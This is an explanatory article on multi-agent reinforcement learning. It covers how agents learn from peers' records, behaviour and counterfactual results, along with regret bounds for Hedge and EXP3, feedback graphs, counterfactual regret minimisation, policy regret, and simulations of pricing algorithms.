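# Learning from other agents' actions in multi-agent reinforcement learning

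## The signals a learning agent can use besides its own results

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The agent is usually a program that controls a robot, a game character or a piece of software. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act and learn in the same environment. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists warehouse robots, autonomous driving, electronic trading and competitive games among the field's applications.

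The simplest way to train a group of agents is to let each one learn only from the rewards that follow its own actions. Each agent then treats its peers, the other agents acting or learning alongside it, as part of the environment. This method is easy to program and often works, but it discards information, because a peer may already have found what the learner is still looking for.

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, are in a warehouse that neither has seen before. Both start each attempt at the same junction. The left aisle leads to the delivery point in three moves, and the right aisle is a dead end. A robot receives a reward of 1 for making a delivery and 0 for anything else. A happens to find the delivery point first. How much B can gain from that depends on what B, or the engineer who trains B, can observe.

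### A game with several learners

Researchers usually model such a situation as a partially observable stochastic game. At each time step the environment has a state $s$, here the positions of both robots and all parcels. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$, such as a camera image, rather than the state itself. It keeps a history $h_i$ of its past observations and actions, and chooses an action $a_i$. All agents choose at once, and their actions form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, and agent $i$ receives its individual reward $R_i(s, \mathbf{a})$.

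Both functions take the joint action as input, and most of the subject's difficulty comes from this. For example, whether B's move forward succeeds depends on whether A is standing in the aisle. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) covers the special case in which all agents receive the same reward. Individual rewards can also represent agents whose interests diverge.

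### Values and the two basic learning rules

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action from what it has observed. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ denotes the probability it gives to action $a_i$ after history $h_i$. The return is the sum of an agent's rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{H-1} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

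Here $H$ is the length of the episode and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery on the third move is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ at the junction.

The action value $Q(h,a)$ is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ after history $h$ and follows its policy from then on. The value $V(h)$ is what it can expect if the policy picks that action too. The difference between them is the advantage:

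$$A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h)$$

Suppose B turns left or right with equal probability and then drives straight on. Turning left is worth 0.81 and turning right is worth 0, so the junction is worth 0.405 on average. The advantage is therefore +0.405 for turning left and −0.405 for turning right.

B does not know these numbers and has to estimate them. Q-learning does so by keeping an estimate for every action and correcting it after each step:

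$$u = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(h',b), \qquad Q(h,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(h,a) + \alpha\,u$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the step, and $b$ ranges over the actions available there. The target $u$ is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and the update moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $u$. Only the estimate for the action actually taken changes, so a reward affects the estimates for earlier actions slowly. Suppose Robot A's estimates all start at 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$. After the first delivery, the estimate for the last move is 0.5 and the others are still 0. After the second, the estimate for the second-to-last move rises to 0.225. The estimate for the left turn at the junction first rises above 0, to about 0.10, on the third successful run.

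Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy's parameters $\psi_i$ directly:

$$\psi_i \leftarrow \psi_i + \alpha\, \hat{A}_i\, \nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and the estimated advantage $\hat{A}_i$ sets the sign and size of the step. The update therefore makes an action more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse. The oldest version of the rule uses the plain return instead of the advantage. Subtracting a baseline from the return, typically an estimate of $V(h)$, makes the gradient estimate less noisy and does not change the expected direction of the update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action.

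Under both rules, B learns nothing until its first delivery. Its rewards are all 0 until then, so its estimates stay at 0 and it wanders at random until it hits the delivery point. Whitehead (1991) analysed this search for a Q-learner on an idealised class of tasks with one rewarded goal. When a random move leads away from the goal more often than towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal. With odds of only 55 to 45 against the learner, each extra step in that distance multiplies the dominant term by about 1.22. The search would take far longer in a real warehouse with hundreds of junctions than in the toy one here, so A's discovery is useful to B.

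### Data that another policy produced

B cannot simply feed A's experience into either rule. The policy gradient is on-policy, meaning its formula assumes that the current policy chose the actions in the data. Q-learning is off-policy. Its update needs only the reward and the next situation that followed an action, and it uses the learner's own estimates to find the best next action, so it does not matter which policy chose the original action. Deep Q-learning, the neural-network version, relies on this when it stores old steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples of them.

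An on-policy method can still use foreign data if it corrects for the difference with an importance weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{learner}}(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{chooser}}(a \mid h)}$$

If A turns left with probability 0.9 and B would do so with probability 0.5, A's left turn enters B's update with weight 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weights multiply along a sequence of moves, so three such moves together have weight 0.17. Large weights cause more trouble. If A makes a move once in twenty tries and B makes it half the time, the move has weight 10, and a single lucky or unlucky record then dominates the update.

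The weight corrects for who chose the action. It does not correct for who else was in the aisle.

### Why the environment seems to change

From B's point of view, A is part of the warehouse. Amato shows that an independent Q-learner in this position estimates the value of its own action averaged over whatever its peers were doing during training. When A changes its route, that average shifts, even though the shelves haven't moved. This problem, called non-stationarity, can keep independent Q-learning from ever converging, and it makes old data misleading. Early deep multi-agent versions of Q-learning did better without a replay buffer, because each agent sampled different past episodes and updated on them separately. A later fix has all agents sample the same episode and time step.

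Agents can fail to coordinate even when each agent's value estimates are perfectly accurate. Two robots meeting head-on avoid a collision if both swerve left or both swerve right. Each robot's estimates then rate left and right equally, so one robot may pick left and the other right, and they collide.

The most common response is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, a critic (a network that estimates values) receives the histories and actions of all agents. Each policy still takes only its own agent's history as input, so the robots can later work without exchanging data. This only partly removes non-stationarity during training. The critic receives A's current action, but the value of a joint action also depends on what A will do afterwards, and A's policy is still changing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore overstates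 the benefit when it says that this arrangement resolves the problem. Amato reports that, under mild assumptions, centralised and independent critics are equivalent in theory for agents with a shared reward. In practice, he reports, they often perform alike, and centralised critics are sometimes worse.

Centralised training helps with learning from peers because, in a simulator, the engineer can log both robots' observations, actions and rewards, and can rerun any moment with a different action. On a real warehouse floor, robot B may have only its camera to learn from.

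### Four further signals

*Results of untaken actions.* B turned right and reached the dead end. If the simulator can rerun the episode from the junction with B turning left and A's moves held fixed, B learns, without driving there, that turning left would have yielded 0.81. This is called a counterfactual update. It requires a way to compute the alternative's result, but it doesn't require A to have succeeded. Holding A's moves fixed can make that result wrong, because A might have braked or blocked the aisle if B had really turned left.

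An agent can learn from a peer's full records. A passes B its log of the successful run: what it observed, which moves it made, and the reward of 1 at the end. B trains on the log as if it had driven the route itself, a practice known as experience sharing. If B replays the steps from last to first, a single pass gives the left turn at the junction a value of about 0.10, which A needed three successful runs to reach. In Whitehead's analysis, $n$ inexperienced Q-learners that pool their experience this way cut the search time roughly in proportion to $1/n$. The search time is still exponential, however, and the result assumes that every learner reads the others' situations, actions and rewards without error. Logs also mislead when the robots differ, for example if A is narrow enough to pass through a gap where B gets stuck.

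B may see only A's behaviour, not its rewards or internal state. For example, it sees A drive into the left aisle with a parcel and come back without one. Learning from such observations is called social learning. Price and Boutilier, in *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner who watches a mentor with similar capabilities finds out what it could do in places it has never visited. B can conclude that the aisle is passable and learn where it leads. It can only guess that the trip was worth making, since A may have been lost or on its way to a charger.

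*Rewards that depend on what peers do.* The warehouse could give both robots a reward of 1 whenever either delivers. This team reward reaches B through the ordinary reward channel, so B needs no log or camera. But B can learn the wrong thing from it. Suppose B is in the dead end, with a baseline near 0, when A makes its first delivery. B's return from the junction is then 0.81, and the policy gradient makes B's right turn more likely. Over many runs this effect averages out, provided that A's success does not depend on B's choice. But if there is only one parcel per episode and A reliably delivers it, B earns 0.81 whichever way it turns and has no reason to learn the route. An agent that collects a shared reward while contributing little is free-riding. Designers have tried to fix this with difference rewards, which subtract what the team would have earned without the agent. Other schemes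 reward an agent for changing what its peers do.

A reward that depends on peers can change B's task, while the other signals (logs, sightings and counterfactual results) give B more information about the task it already has.

| Signal | What must be observable | What it can speed up | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of untaken actions | Peers' actions, and a payoff rule or simulator that gives the result of each alternative | Comparing actions without trying each one | Action values, if peers would have reacted to the alternative |
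| Peers' full records | Peers' observations, actions and rewards; for on-policy learners also their action probabilities | The first success when rewards are rare | Estimates, if the peer had other abilities, another policy or other company |
| Peers' visible behaviour | Peers' movements and their effects | Exploration of places the learner has not visited | Goals, if the learner copies a peer that wants something else or is mistaken |
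| Rewards that depend on peers | The joint result, or the peers' actions and responses | Coordination on tasks that need several agents | The objective itself, which may come to favour idleness, manipulation or collusion |

### Where these ideas come from

Game theorists have long used the payoffs of untaken actions, which they call forgone payoffs. In a game with a known payoff table, a player who has seen the opponent's move can look up what every other choice would have earned. *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1997) models a player who counts the payoff of the chosen strategy in full and multiplies the payoffs of all the others by a weight $\delta$. When $\delta = 0$, the player learns only from the payoffs it received, as in plain reinforcement, and when $\delta = 1$, it counts forgone payoffs as much as real ones, as does a player who forms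 beliefs about the opponent from past play and responds to them. When the model was fitted to three sets of data from experimental games, $\delta$ was generally around 0.5, so people seem to consider forgone payoffs but give them less weight than real ones. This finding about people does not show that 0.5 is a good setting for a machine.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) is the usual starting point for work on agents that pass information to one another. Tan's Q-learning hunters, which could see only a limited distance, chased randomly moving prey on a small grid. They received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every other move. Tan compared hunters that learned independently with hunters that shared what they currently saw, their successful episodes, or their learned policies.

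When one hunter could catch the prey alone, sharing episodes or policies sped up learning but did not change final performance. To share episodes, a hunter that made a capture sent the whole episode to its partner, which replayed it to update its own estimates. Episodes from an expert hunter that always took the shortest path helped more than episodes from a fellow novice. The setting suited this method because several hunters could occupy the same cell. They hardly got in each other's way, so one hunter's episode showed roughly what would have happened to the other if it had taken the same actions.

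Sharing current sightings helped when the hunters could see far enough. At the shortest range, it hindered training because a short-sighted partner lost the prey before the other hunter could learn to follow.

When a capture required two hunters, independent hunters each chased the nearest prey, which was often not the one their partner was chasing, and they never got good at the task. Hunters that could also see their partner learned more slowly at first, because they had many more situations to learn about, but then overtook the independent hunters and stayed ahead. In Tan's experiments, then, sharing records helped hunters find sooner a policy they would have found anyway, while seeing the partner made a better policy possible. A hunter can only coordinate with a partner if it takes the partner's position into account.

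Later work with neural networks found that even the gain in speed depends on which records the agents share. In *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019) trained pairs of deep Q-learners to balance a pole on a cart, each in its own copy of the task. Exchanging randomly chosen records gave no improvement over an agent learning alone. When each agent asked for records from situations it had rarely met, they needed 51% fewer episodes to master the task.

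## Updating on actions the agent did not take

With a counterfactual update, robot B can learn the value of the left turn without taking it. The theory of online learning, which studies repeated decisions in a world that may change in any way, quantifies how much such updates help. It reduces the problem to a single repeated choice. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks one of $K$ actions, such as one of 100 routes, and every action has a loss between 0 and 1 in that round. (A reward $r$ on the same scale becomes a loss of $1-r$.) Peers affect the losses, since the delay on a route depends on where the other robots went.

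### Regret, and what the learner sees

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight:

$$\text{regret} = \big[\ell_1(a_1) + \dots + \ell_T(a_T)\big] - \min_{b}\,\big[\ell_1(b) + \dots + \ell_T(b)\big]$$

Here $a_t$ is the action chosen in round $t$, and $\ell_t(b)$ is the loss of action $b$ in that round. If a robot loses 4,200 over 10,000 rounds and the best fixed route would have lost 4,000, its regret is 200, or 0.02 per round. A learner counts as successful if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This is a modest standard, because a robot can have low regret and still deliver late every day if no single route is good.

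After each round, a learner with full feedback sees the losses of all $K$ actions, while a learner with bandit feedback sees only the loss of the action it chose. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) illustrates full feedback with an investor who puts everything into one stock each day but can see every stock's closing price. Its example of bandit feedback is a website that shows each visitor one advertisement and never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on another.

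With either kind of feedback, the learner has to randomise. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) point out in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that, for any deterministic rule, some sequence of losses produces a regret of at least $T/2$. An opponent that can predict the learner's next choice can assign the loss to that choice.

### Hedge and EXP3

The standard algorithm for full feedback is Hedge, also called exponential weights. It works as follows:

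1. Start a running total $L(a) = 0$ for every action.
2. In each round, choose action $a$ with probability $p(a) = e^{-\eta L(a)} / \sum_{b} e^{-\eta L(b)}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate.
3. Observe the losses of all $K$ actions and add each one to its action's total.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a simple update rule for payoffs of 0 or 1, in which an action's weight doubles whenever its payoff is 1, whether or not the learner chose it. Suppose two routes start with equal weights, and in each of the first three rounds the left route has a payoff of 1 and the right route has a payoff of 0. The weights are then 8 to 1, so the learner goes left with probability 8/9, even if it has gone right every time so far.

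EXP3 adapts Hedge to bandit feedback by changing the third step. The learner sees one loss, so it replaces the missing ones with estimates:

$$\tilde\ell(a) = \begin{cases} \ell(a)/p(a) & \text{if the learner chose } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the learner picks an action with probability 0.1 and the action's loss is 0.5, the estimated loss is 5 in rounds when the learner picks it and 0 in all others, which averages to the correct 0.5. As with importance weights, the estimates are correct on average but noisy, and the noise is worst for actions the learner rarely picks.

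The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives bounds on the expected regret of both algorithms when the losses do not depend on the learner's past choices:

$$\text{Hedge: } \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T \ln K} \qquad\qquad \text{EXP3: } \sqrt{2\,T K \ln K}$$

The first bound uses $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln K / T}$ and the second uses $\eta = \sqrt{2 \ln K/(KT)}$. For $K = 100$ actions and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, Hedge's regret is at most about 152 and EXP3's is at most about 3,035. To guarantee an average regret of at most 0.05 per round, Hedge needs about 920 rounds and EXP3 about 368,000.

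The missing information accounts for a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, here 10, in this twentyfold gap. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the proofs, since a sharper argument works for Hedge but not for EXP3. A better bandit algorithm cannot close the gap. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, the learner can try each action about 100 times, which is too few to tell reliably whether one of them is better by 0.1. Missing an advantage of that size in every round adds 1,000 to the regret, and the best possible worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, which is also 1,000 here before constants. Hedge's bound of 152 matches the theoretical minimum when $K$ and $T$ are large.

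These are worst-case figures. If each action's losses come from a fixed distribution, full feedback has an even larger relative advantage. The regret of a learner that always follows the best action so far stops growing with $T$, while the textbook's bounds for bandit learners in this setting grow with $\ln T$. Regret also stops growing with $T$ for a learner that sees only one result per round but can choose which action's result to see, whichever action it takes. So in a stable environment, the difficulty comes more from having to take a bad action to see how bad it is than from seeing only one result. A peer that takes the action instead removes that difficulty, provided the learner would have gotten the same result.

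### When an action reveals some of the others

Most real cases lie between full feedback and bandit feedback. A robot driving down one aisle may see how congested the neighbouring aisles are, but not those at the far end of the building. A feedback graph describes such cases with one node per action and an arrow from $i$ to $j$ if choosing $i$ reveals the loss of $j$. Under full feedback the graph has every possible arrow, while under bandit feedback each node points only to itself.

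Exp3.G, an algorithm by Alon and colleagues, differs from EXP3 only in that it divides an observed loss by the probability of *seeing* it, which is the total probability of all the actions that reveal it. If ten aisles reveal one another and the robot enters each with probability 0.01, it sees each one's loss with probability 0.1, and the largest correction factor falls from 100 to 10.

When every action reveals at least its own loss, regret depends on the graph's independence number $\alpha$, the size of the largest set of actions none of which reveals another. Eldowa (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, gives a bound of order $\sqrt{\alpha T (1 + \ln(K/\alpha))}$ for graphs in which revealing is mutual. With 100 routes in ten groups of ten that reveal one another, $\alpha$ is 10, and the expression comes to about 575 for 10,000 rounds. It would be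 about 237 under full feedback and 1,000 under bandit feedback. (Constants are missing from all three, so only their ratios mean anything.)

A learner can sometimes do well without seeing the result of its own action. Alon and colleagues describe a police officer who stands at one of $K$ places each day and reads a report of the crimes committed everywhere else. The officer never learns whether a crime would have happened where he stood. His regret still grows at the full-feedback rate, because he can learn about that place on any day he stands elsewhere. Regret grows faster, as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$, if only one special action reveals anything, for instance if a robot had to give up a delivery round and go to the control desk to find out how any of the routes had done. If no choice reveals some action's loss, regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

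The engineer also has to log which results the learner *could* have seen, not just those it did see, because Exp3.G needs the probability of each observation. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (2016) shows that if the learner never sees the whole graph and an adversary sets both losses and graphs, worst-case regret is again of order $\sqrt{KT}$, no matter how small the graphs' independence numbers are.

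### Regret matching by hand

In 2000, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published regret matching, a still simpler full-feedback rule. For each action, the learner adds up how much more it would have earned in each past round by playing that action, given what the opponent did. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to these totals, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it chooses uniformly.

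Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In the first round the learner happens to play rock and the opponent plays paper. The learner gets −1. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In round two the learner therefore plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Here are four rounds against an opponent that alternates between paper and rock, with all triples in the order rock, paper, scissors:

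| Round | Probabilities | Learner | Opponent | Payoff | Total regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | rock | paper | −1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | scissors | rock | −1 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | paper | paper | 0 | 0, 3, 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | paper | rock | 1 | −1, 3, 1 |

In round five the learner plays paper with probability 3/4. This is sensible because always playing paper would have earned 2 over these rounds, while the learner earned −1. After round one, a learner that saw only its own payoffs would have known that rock had lost but would have had no reason to prefer paper to scissors.

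Regret matching needs no learning rate, but its regret bound grows with $\sqrt{KT}$, which is weaker than Hedge's when there are many actions. If two such learners play a zero-sum game (one side's gain is the other's loss), the *average* of each player's policies over time approaches an equilibrium, here 1/3 for each move. The current policies may keep cycling, so anyone who trains agents this way should save the average policy rather than the last one.

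### Games with hidden information

In poker, a player cannot look up what another action would have earned, because that depends on cards it has not seen. The game also has too many complete strategies to keep a regret total for each. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, solves both problems by keeping a separate set of regret totals at each decision point. A decision point, or information set, is a group of situations the player cannot tell apart, such as all deals in which it holds a king and faces a bet.

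The value of an action $a$ at information set $I$ is

$$v_i(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}(h)\, u_i(h,a)$$

Here $h$ ranges over the possible true situations. The weight $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the other players would produce $h$ if player $i$ always chose the actions that lead there. The last factor, $u_i(h,a)$, is player $i$'s expected payoff after action $a$ in $h$ if everyone then follows their current policies to the end.

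For example, suppose a player with a king faces a bet in a three-card game. The opponent is equally likely to hold the ace or the queen, and currently always bets with the ace and bets half the time with the queen. The weights are 0.5 for the ace and 0.25 for the queen. Calling loses 2 against the ace and wins 2 against the queen, so its value is $-1 + 0.5 = -0.5$. Folding loses 1 either way, so its value is −0.75. If the player currently calls half the time, the average value is −0.625, so the regret is +0.125 for calling and −0.125 for folding. If the regret totals started at zero, regret matching would make the player always call in the next iteration.

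The algorithm does this at every information set, adds the new regrets to the old totals and repeats. It works because a player's regret over the whole game cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets, if players remember what they have seen and done. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies therefore approach an equilibrium. This guarantee does not hold for games with more players or partly shared interests.

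Each iteration of the basic version visits the entire game tree, which is impossible for large games. Sampling versions visit only part of it. External sampling draws the cards and the opponents' moves at random but still tries all of the learner's own actions. Outcome sampling plays a single line to the end and divides the result by the probability of having sampled that line. This makes it close to EXP3. Each iteration takes very little computation, but the learner gives up full feedback, so its estimates are noisy in the same way. Both variants replace the exact regrets with estimates that are right on average, so training takes more iterations and the guarantees hold only with high probability.

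### Where the missing results come from

Poker programs compute the results of actions they did not take from the known rules of the game, and robots can get these results from a simulator. Computing them from known rules is the oldest approach, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi trace to James Hannan's 1957 work on repeated games.

An agent can sometimes use a payoff formula and its peers' actions to calculate what an action it did not take would have earned. In a first-price auction, a bidder who values an item at 10, bids 6 and sees a rival win with 7 can work out that a bid of 7.50 would have earned 2.50. Pricing algorithms can make similar calculations from rivals' prices and an estimate of demand, which may change the prices a market eventually reaches.

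With less knowledge, the learner may be able to compute only a range for an action's average reward. Suppose B has a log of A's choices and rewards, but A picked its routes using radio warnings that B cannot hear. A went left in 80% of its runs and earned 0.7 on average when it did. The reward for going left in the other 20% is unknown, but must lie between 0 and 1. Always going left would therefore earn between 0.56 and 0.76 on average. Such ranges never rule out an action by themselves, because the ranges for any two actions always overlap. They help once B adds its own trials. If B finds that the right aisle reliably yields 0.85, it can drop the left one without trying it. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) place such questions in a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining, and treat the transfer of logged data to a bandit learner as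 one of the field's basic tasks.

If there are no rules and no formula, the learner can train a model to supply the missing results.

### A learned counterfactual model

An ordinary world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. To evaluate an action the learner didn't take, it has to predict the future from scratch, including everything the learner doesn't control. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov et al., 2026) trains a counterfactual world model, which also receives a record of what actually happened. Its task is to edit that record so that only the consequences of the action change.

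Their learning rule builds on the policy gradient. From a state in a real rollout, the model generates several alternative continuations in which the policy draws its actions anew but the environment's random events stay the same. The learner compares each continuation's return with the average return of the others, and the difference replaces the advantage. The learner therefore updates on actions it never took, and luck that affects all continuations equally cancels out. If the counterfactuals are exact, the gradient is correct on average. Kim and colleagues prove that it is also less noisy than one from independently simulated continuations, provided that the standard deviation of luck that no action can change is large enough relative to that of the actions' own effects. With the groups of four they used, a ratio of about 3.8 suffices.

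In one of their tests, several agents each privately see a whole number between −10 and 10 and must name a number in the same range. All agents receive the same reward, which is the negative of the sum of their squared errors, so the best policy is to name the number one sees. Suppose an agent sees 3 and names 5, and the reward is −104. Its own error contributes 4 to the penalty and the others' errors contribute 100, so naming 3 would have brought a reward of −100. A counterfactual model can use the observed reward in this way, while an ordinary model has to predict the other agents' errors.

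In six trials with different numbers of agents, standard policy-gradient methods got rapidly worse as the group grew. Exact counterfactuals mostly outperformed exact independent simulations, but with ten agents and groups of four, each update takes 31 runs of the environment. For the same number of runs, an earlier method that learns a baseline in hindsight did better than exact counterfactuals. With the learned counterfactual model, the new rule needs only one real run per update, and it also outperformed the earlier method. The model was easier to train than an ordinary one, even with many agents.

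This is good evidence that a learned model can separate an agent's own contribution from its peers', which is also the aim of the counterfactual baselines used in teams. But the test suits the method well, because the agents' errors add up. The agents also act only once, all at the same time, so none could have responded to a different choice by another, and it is correct to hold the others' actions fixed in this test.

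Training also required pairs of outcomes with the same random events, which usually requires a simulator. Kim and colleagues avoided the need for pairs in a game where a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. They trained an image-generating world model on ordinary play, ran it backwards to recover the noise behind an observed frame, and then ran it forwards from that noise with a different action. Agents trained this way hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with the same model used in the ordinary way. But the 7.9% figure has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across fifteen runs. A few failed runs probably explain much of the difference, so the method may help mainly by making such runs less common.

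### When the model is wrong

EXP3's estimates are noisy but correct on average, whereas a model's errors do not average out. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, the bias in the gradient is at most proportional to the model's average error in predicting returns. Their bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training pairs and grows roughly with the square of the episode's length. It assumes that the training data cover the situations reached in the imagined continuations.

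A rough calculation shows that a flawed model is most useful early in training. If Hedge receives losses that are each wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, its total loss and the best action's total can each be off by $\varepsilon T$, so its regret bound rises by $2\varepsilon T$. With 100 actions, 10,000 rounds and errors of up to 0.05, the bound is about 1,150, compared with 3,035 for EXP3. But the added term grows in proportion to $T$, so EXP3 has the better guarantee from about 83,000 rounds onward.

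If the model overrates an action, the learner will try it and discover the error, but if the model underrates a good action, the learner may never take it and so never get a real result that corrects the model. Some real exploration is therefore a sensible precaution. The learner can also use real results to remove the model's bias. It takes the model's prediction $m(a)$ for every action and, for the one it chose, adds the error $\ell(a) - m(a)$ divided by the probability of that choice. This estimate is correct on average however bad the model is, and a better model makes it less noisy.

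### When peers would have responded

Even a perfect model of the environment gives the wrong answer if the peers would have acted differently. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the classic example. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the peer plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

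With the peer's move held fixed, defecting always earns more than cooperating, 5 instead of 3 if the peer cooperated and 1 instead of 0 if the peer defected. Hedge and regret matching therefore both learn to defect. A learner that defects for 10,000 rounds earns 10,004 and has no regret, because cooperating against the same sequence of peer moves would have earned only 3. But if the learner had cooperated throughout, the peer would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 30,000.

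Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning in such cases. It compares the learner with someone who secretly plays another sequence while the opponent goes on reacting to the original one. They propose policy regret instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

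The loss $f_t$ now depends on all of the learner's actions $X_1,\dots,X_t$ so far. The second sum is what the learner would have lost if it had played $y$ from the start and the opponent had responded to $y$. In the example, permanent defection has a policy regret of 19,996 payoff units. Permanent cooperation has zero policy regret, but its ordinary regret is 20,000, because defecting against a peer that always cooperates would have earned 50,000. The two measures can therefore conflict, and a designer has to choose between them.

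Ordinary regret is the appropriate measure for computing equilibria, as poker programs do, because, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note, an equilibrium is itself a situation in which no player gains by deviating *provided the others do not react*. Policy regret is more appropriate for an agent that has to earn as much as possible from peers who remember what it did.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory, since the opponent may punish the learner forever for its first move. If the opponent remembers only the last $m$ rounds, Arora and colleagues have a simple remedy. The learner repeats each action for a batch of more than $m$ rounds and passes only the batch's average loss to an ordinary algorithm such as EXP3. Against tit for tat with batches of ten, the learner can then see that cooperating earns more, because a cooperative batch that follows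 a defecting one earns 2.7 per round, while a defecting batch that follows a cooperative one earns 1.4.

However, learning in batches means the learner updates less often, so the guarantee weakens from order $\sqrt{T}$ to order $T^{2/3}$. For EXP3, its main term is $(m+1)(7K\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. With 100 actions, 10,000 rounds and a memory of one round, this is about 13,700, which is more than the learner could lose in total. The term falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 26,000 rounds.

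*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that no algorithm can avoid the slower rate under bandit feedback when the learner incurs an extra loss each time it changes its action, which is a mild form of opponent memory. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) gives the intuition that the learner can find out which action is better only by switching between them, and every switch adds to its loss. A learner with full feedback can compare actions without switching, so its regret stays of order $\sqrt{T}$ despite the extra loss. Seeing the results of untaken actions therefore helps even more here than in the basic problem.

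Holding one action through each batch is not quite optimal. In *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, Gan (2026) found the exact regret rate when switching actions incurs a fee, and it is lower than the batch method's by a logarithmic factor. Gan's algorithm switches at random moments within each block and gives extra weight to the losses just before and after a switch, when the two actions face the most similar conditions.

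The fee is a special case, though, because the learner knows in advance what a switch will cost. To work out how a peer would have treated a learner with a different history, the engineer needs a model of the peer, even if the learner sees the current round's results for all actions. In a simulator, the engineer can rerun the episode from the junction and let A's current policy choose its moves instead of replaying the logged ones. If B's left turn makes A brake, the rerun will include the braking. Counterfactual regret minimisation likewise fixes opponents' policies rather than their moves. The reruns are noisier than replays because A's random choices also vary, and they still leave out the possibility that A learns from what B did and later changes its policy.

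## Pricing algorithms with and without updates on untaken actions

Counterfactual updates lead a single learner to defect against a peer that plays tit for tat. When every agent is learning, the choice of update can also determine which policies the group settles on. Economists have studied this effect most closely in pricing, because many sellers now use algorithms to set prices and regulators fear that these algorithms will learn to keep prices high.

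### Two sellers in a simulated market

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulates two sellers of an identical product. Each unit costs 2 to make. Buyers want one unit in total per round and will pay up to 10 for it, so a monopolist would charge 10. The cheaper seller gets the whole sale, and the two split it if their prices are equal. Each seller picks from 100 evenly spaced prices. The one-round game has two equilibria, one in which both sellers charge 2.03 and one in which both charge 2.13. If both charged the same higher price, either seller could earn more by lowering its price one step.

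Both sellers use Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, so only the current round's profit counts. They keep one estimate per price and have no memory of earlier prices, so they cannot punish each other for price cuts. In each round, a seller charges the price with the highest estimate. The starting estimates are random numbers between 10 and 20, more than any price can earn, so every price looks worth trying until the seller has tried it.

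Asker and colleagues compared two ways of updating these estimates. A chosen-price learner updates only the estimate for the price it charged. A counterfactual learner uses the other seller's price to calculate what each of its own 100 prices would have earned, then updates all 100 estimates.

In all 100 runs, two counterfactual learners settled on a price of 2.13 after about 105 rounds. Chosen-price learners took up to 4,600 rounds and settled on higher prices, with a median of 8.34 and a minimum of 5.06.

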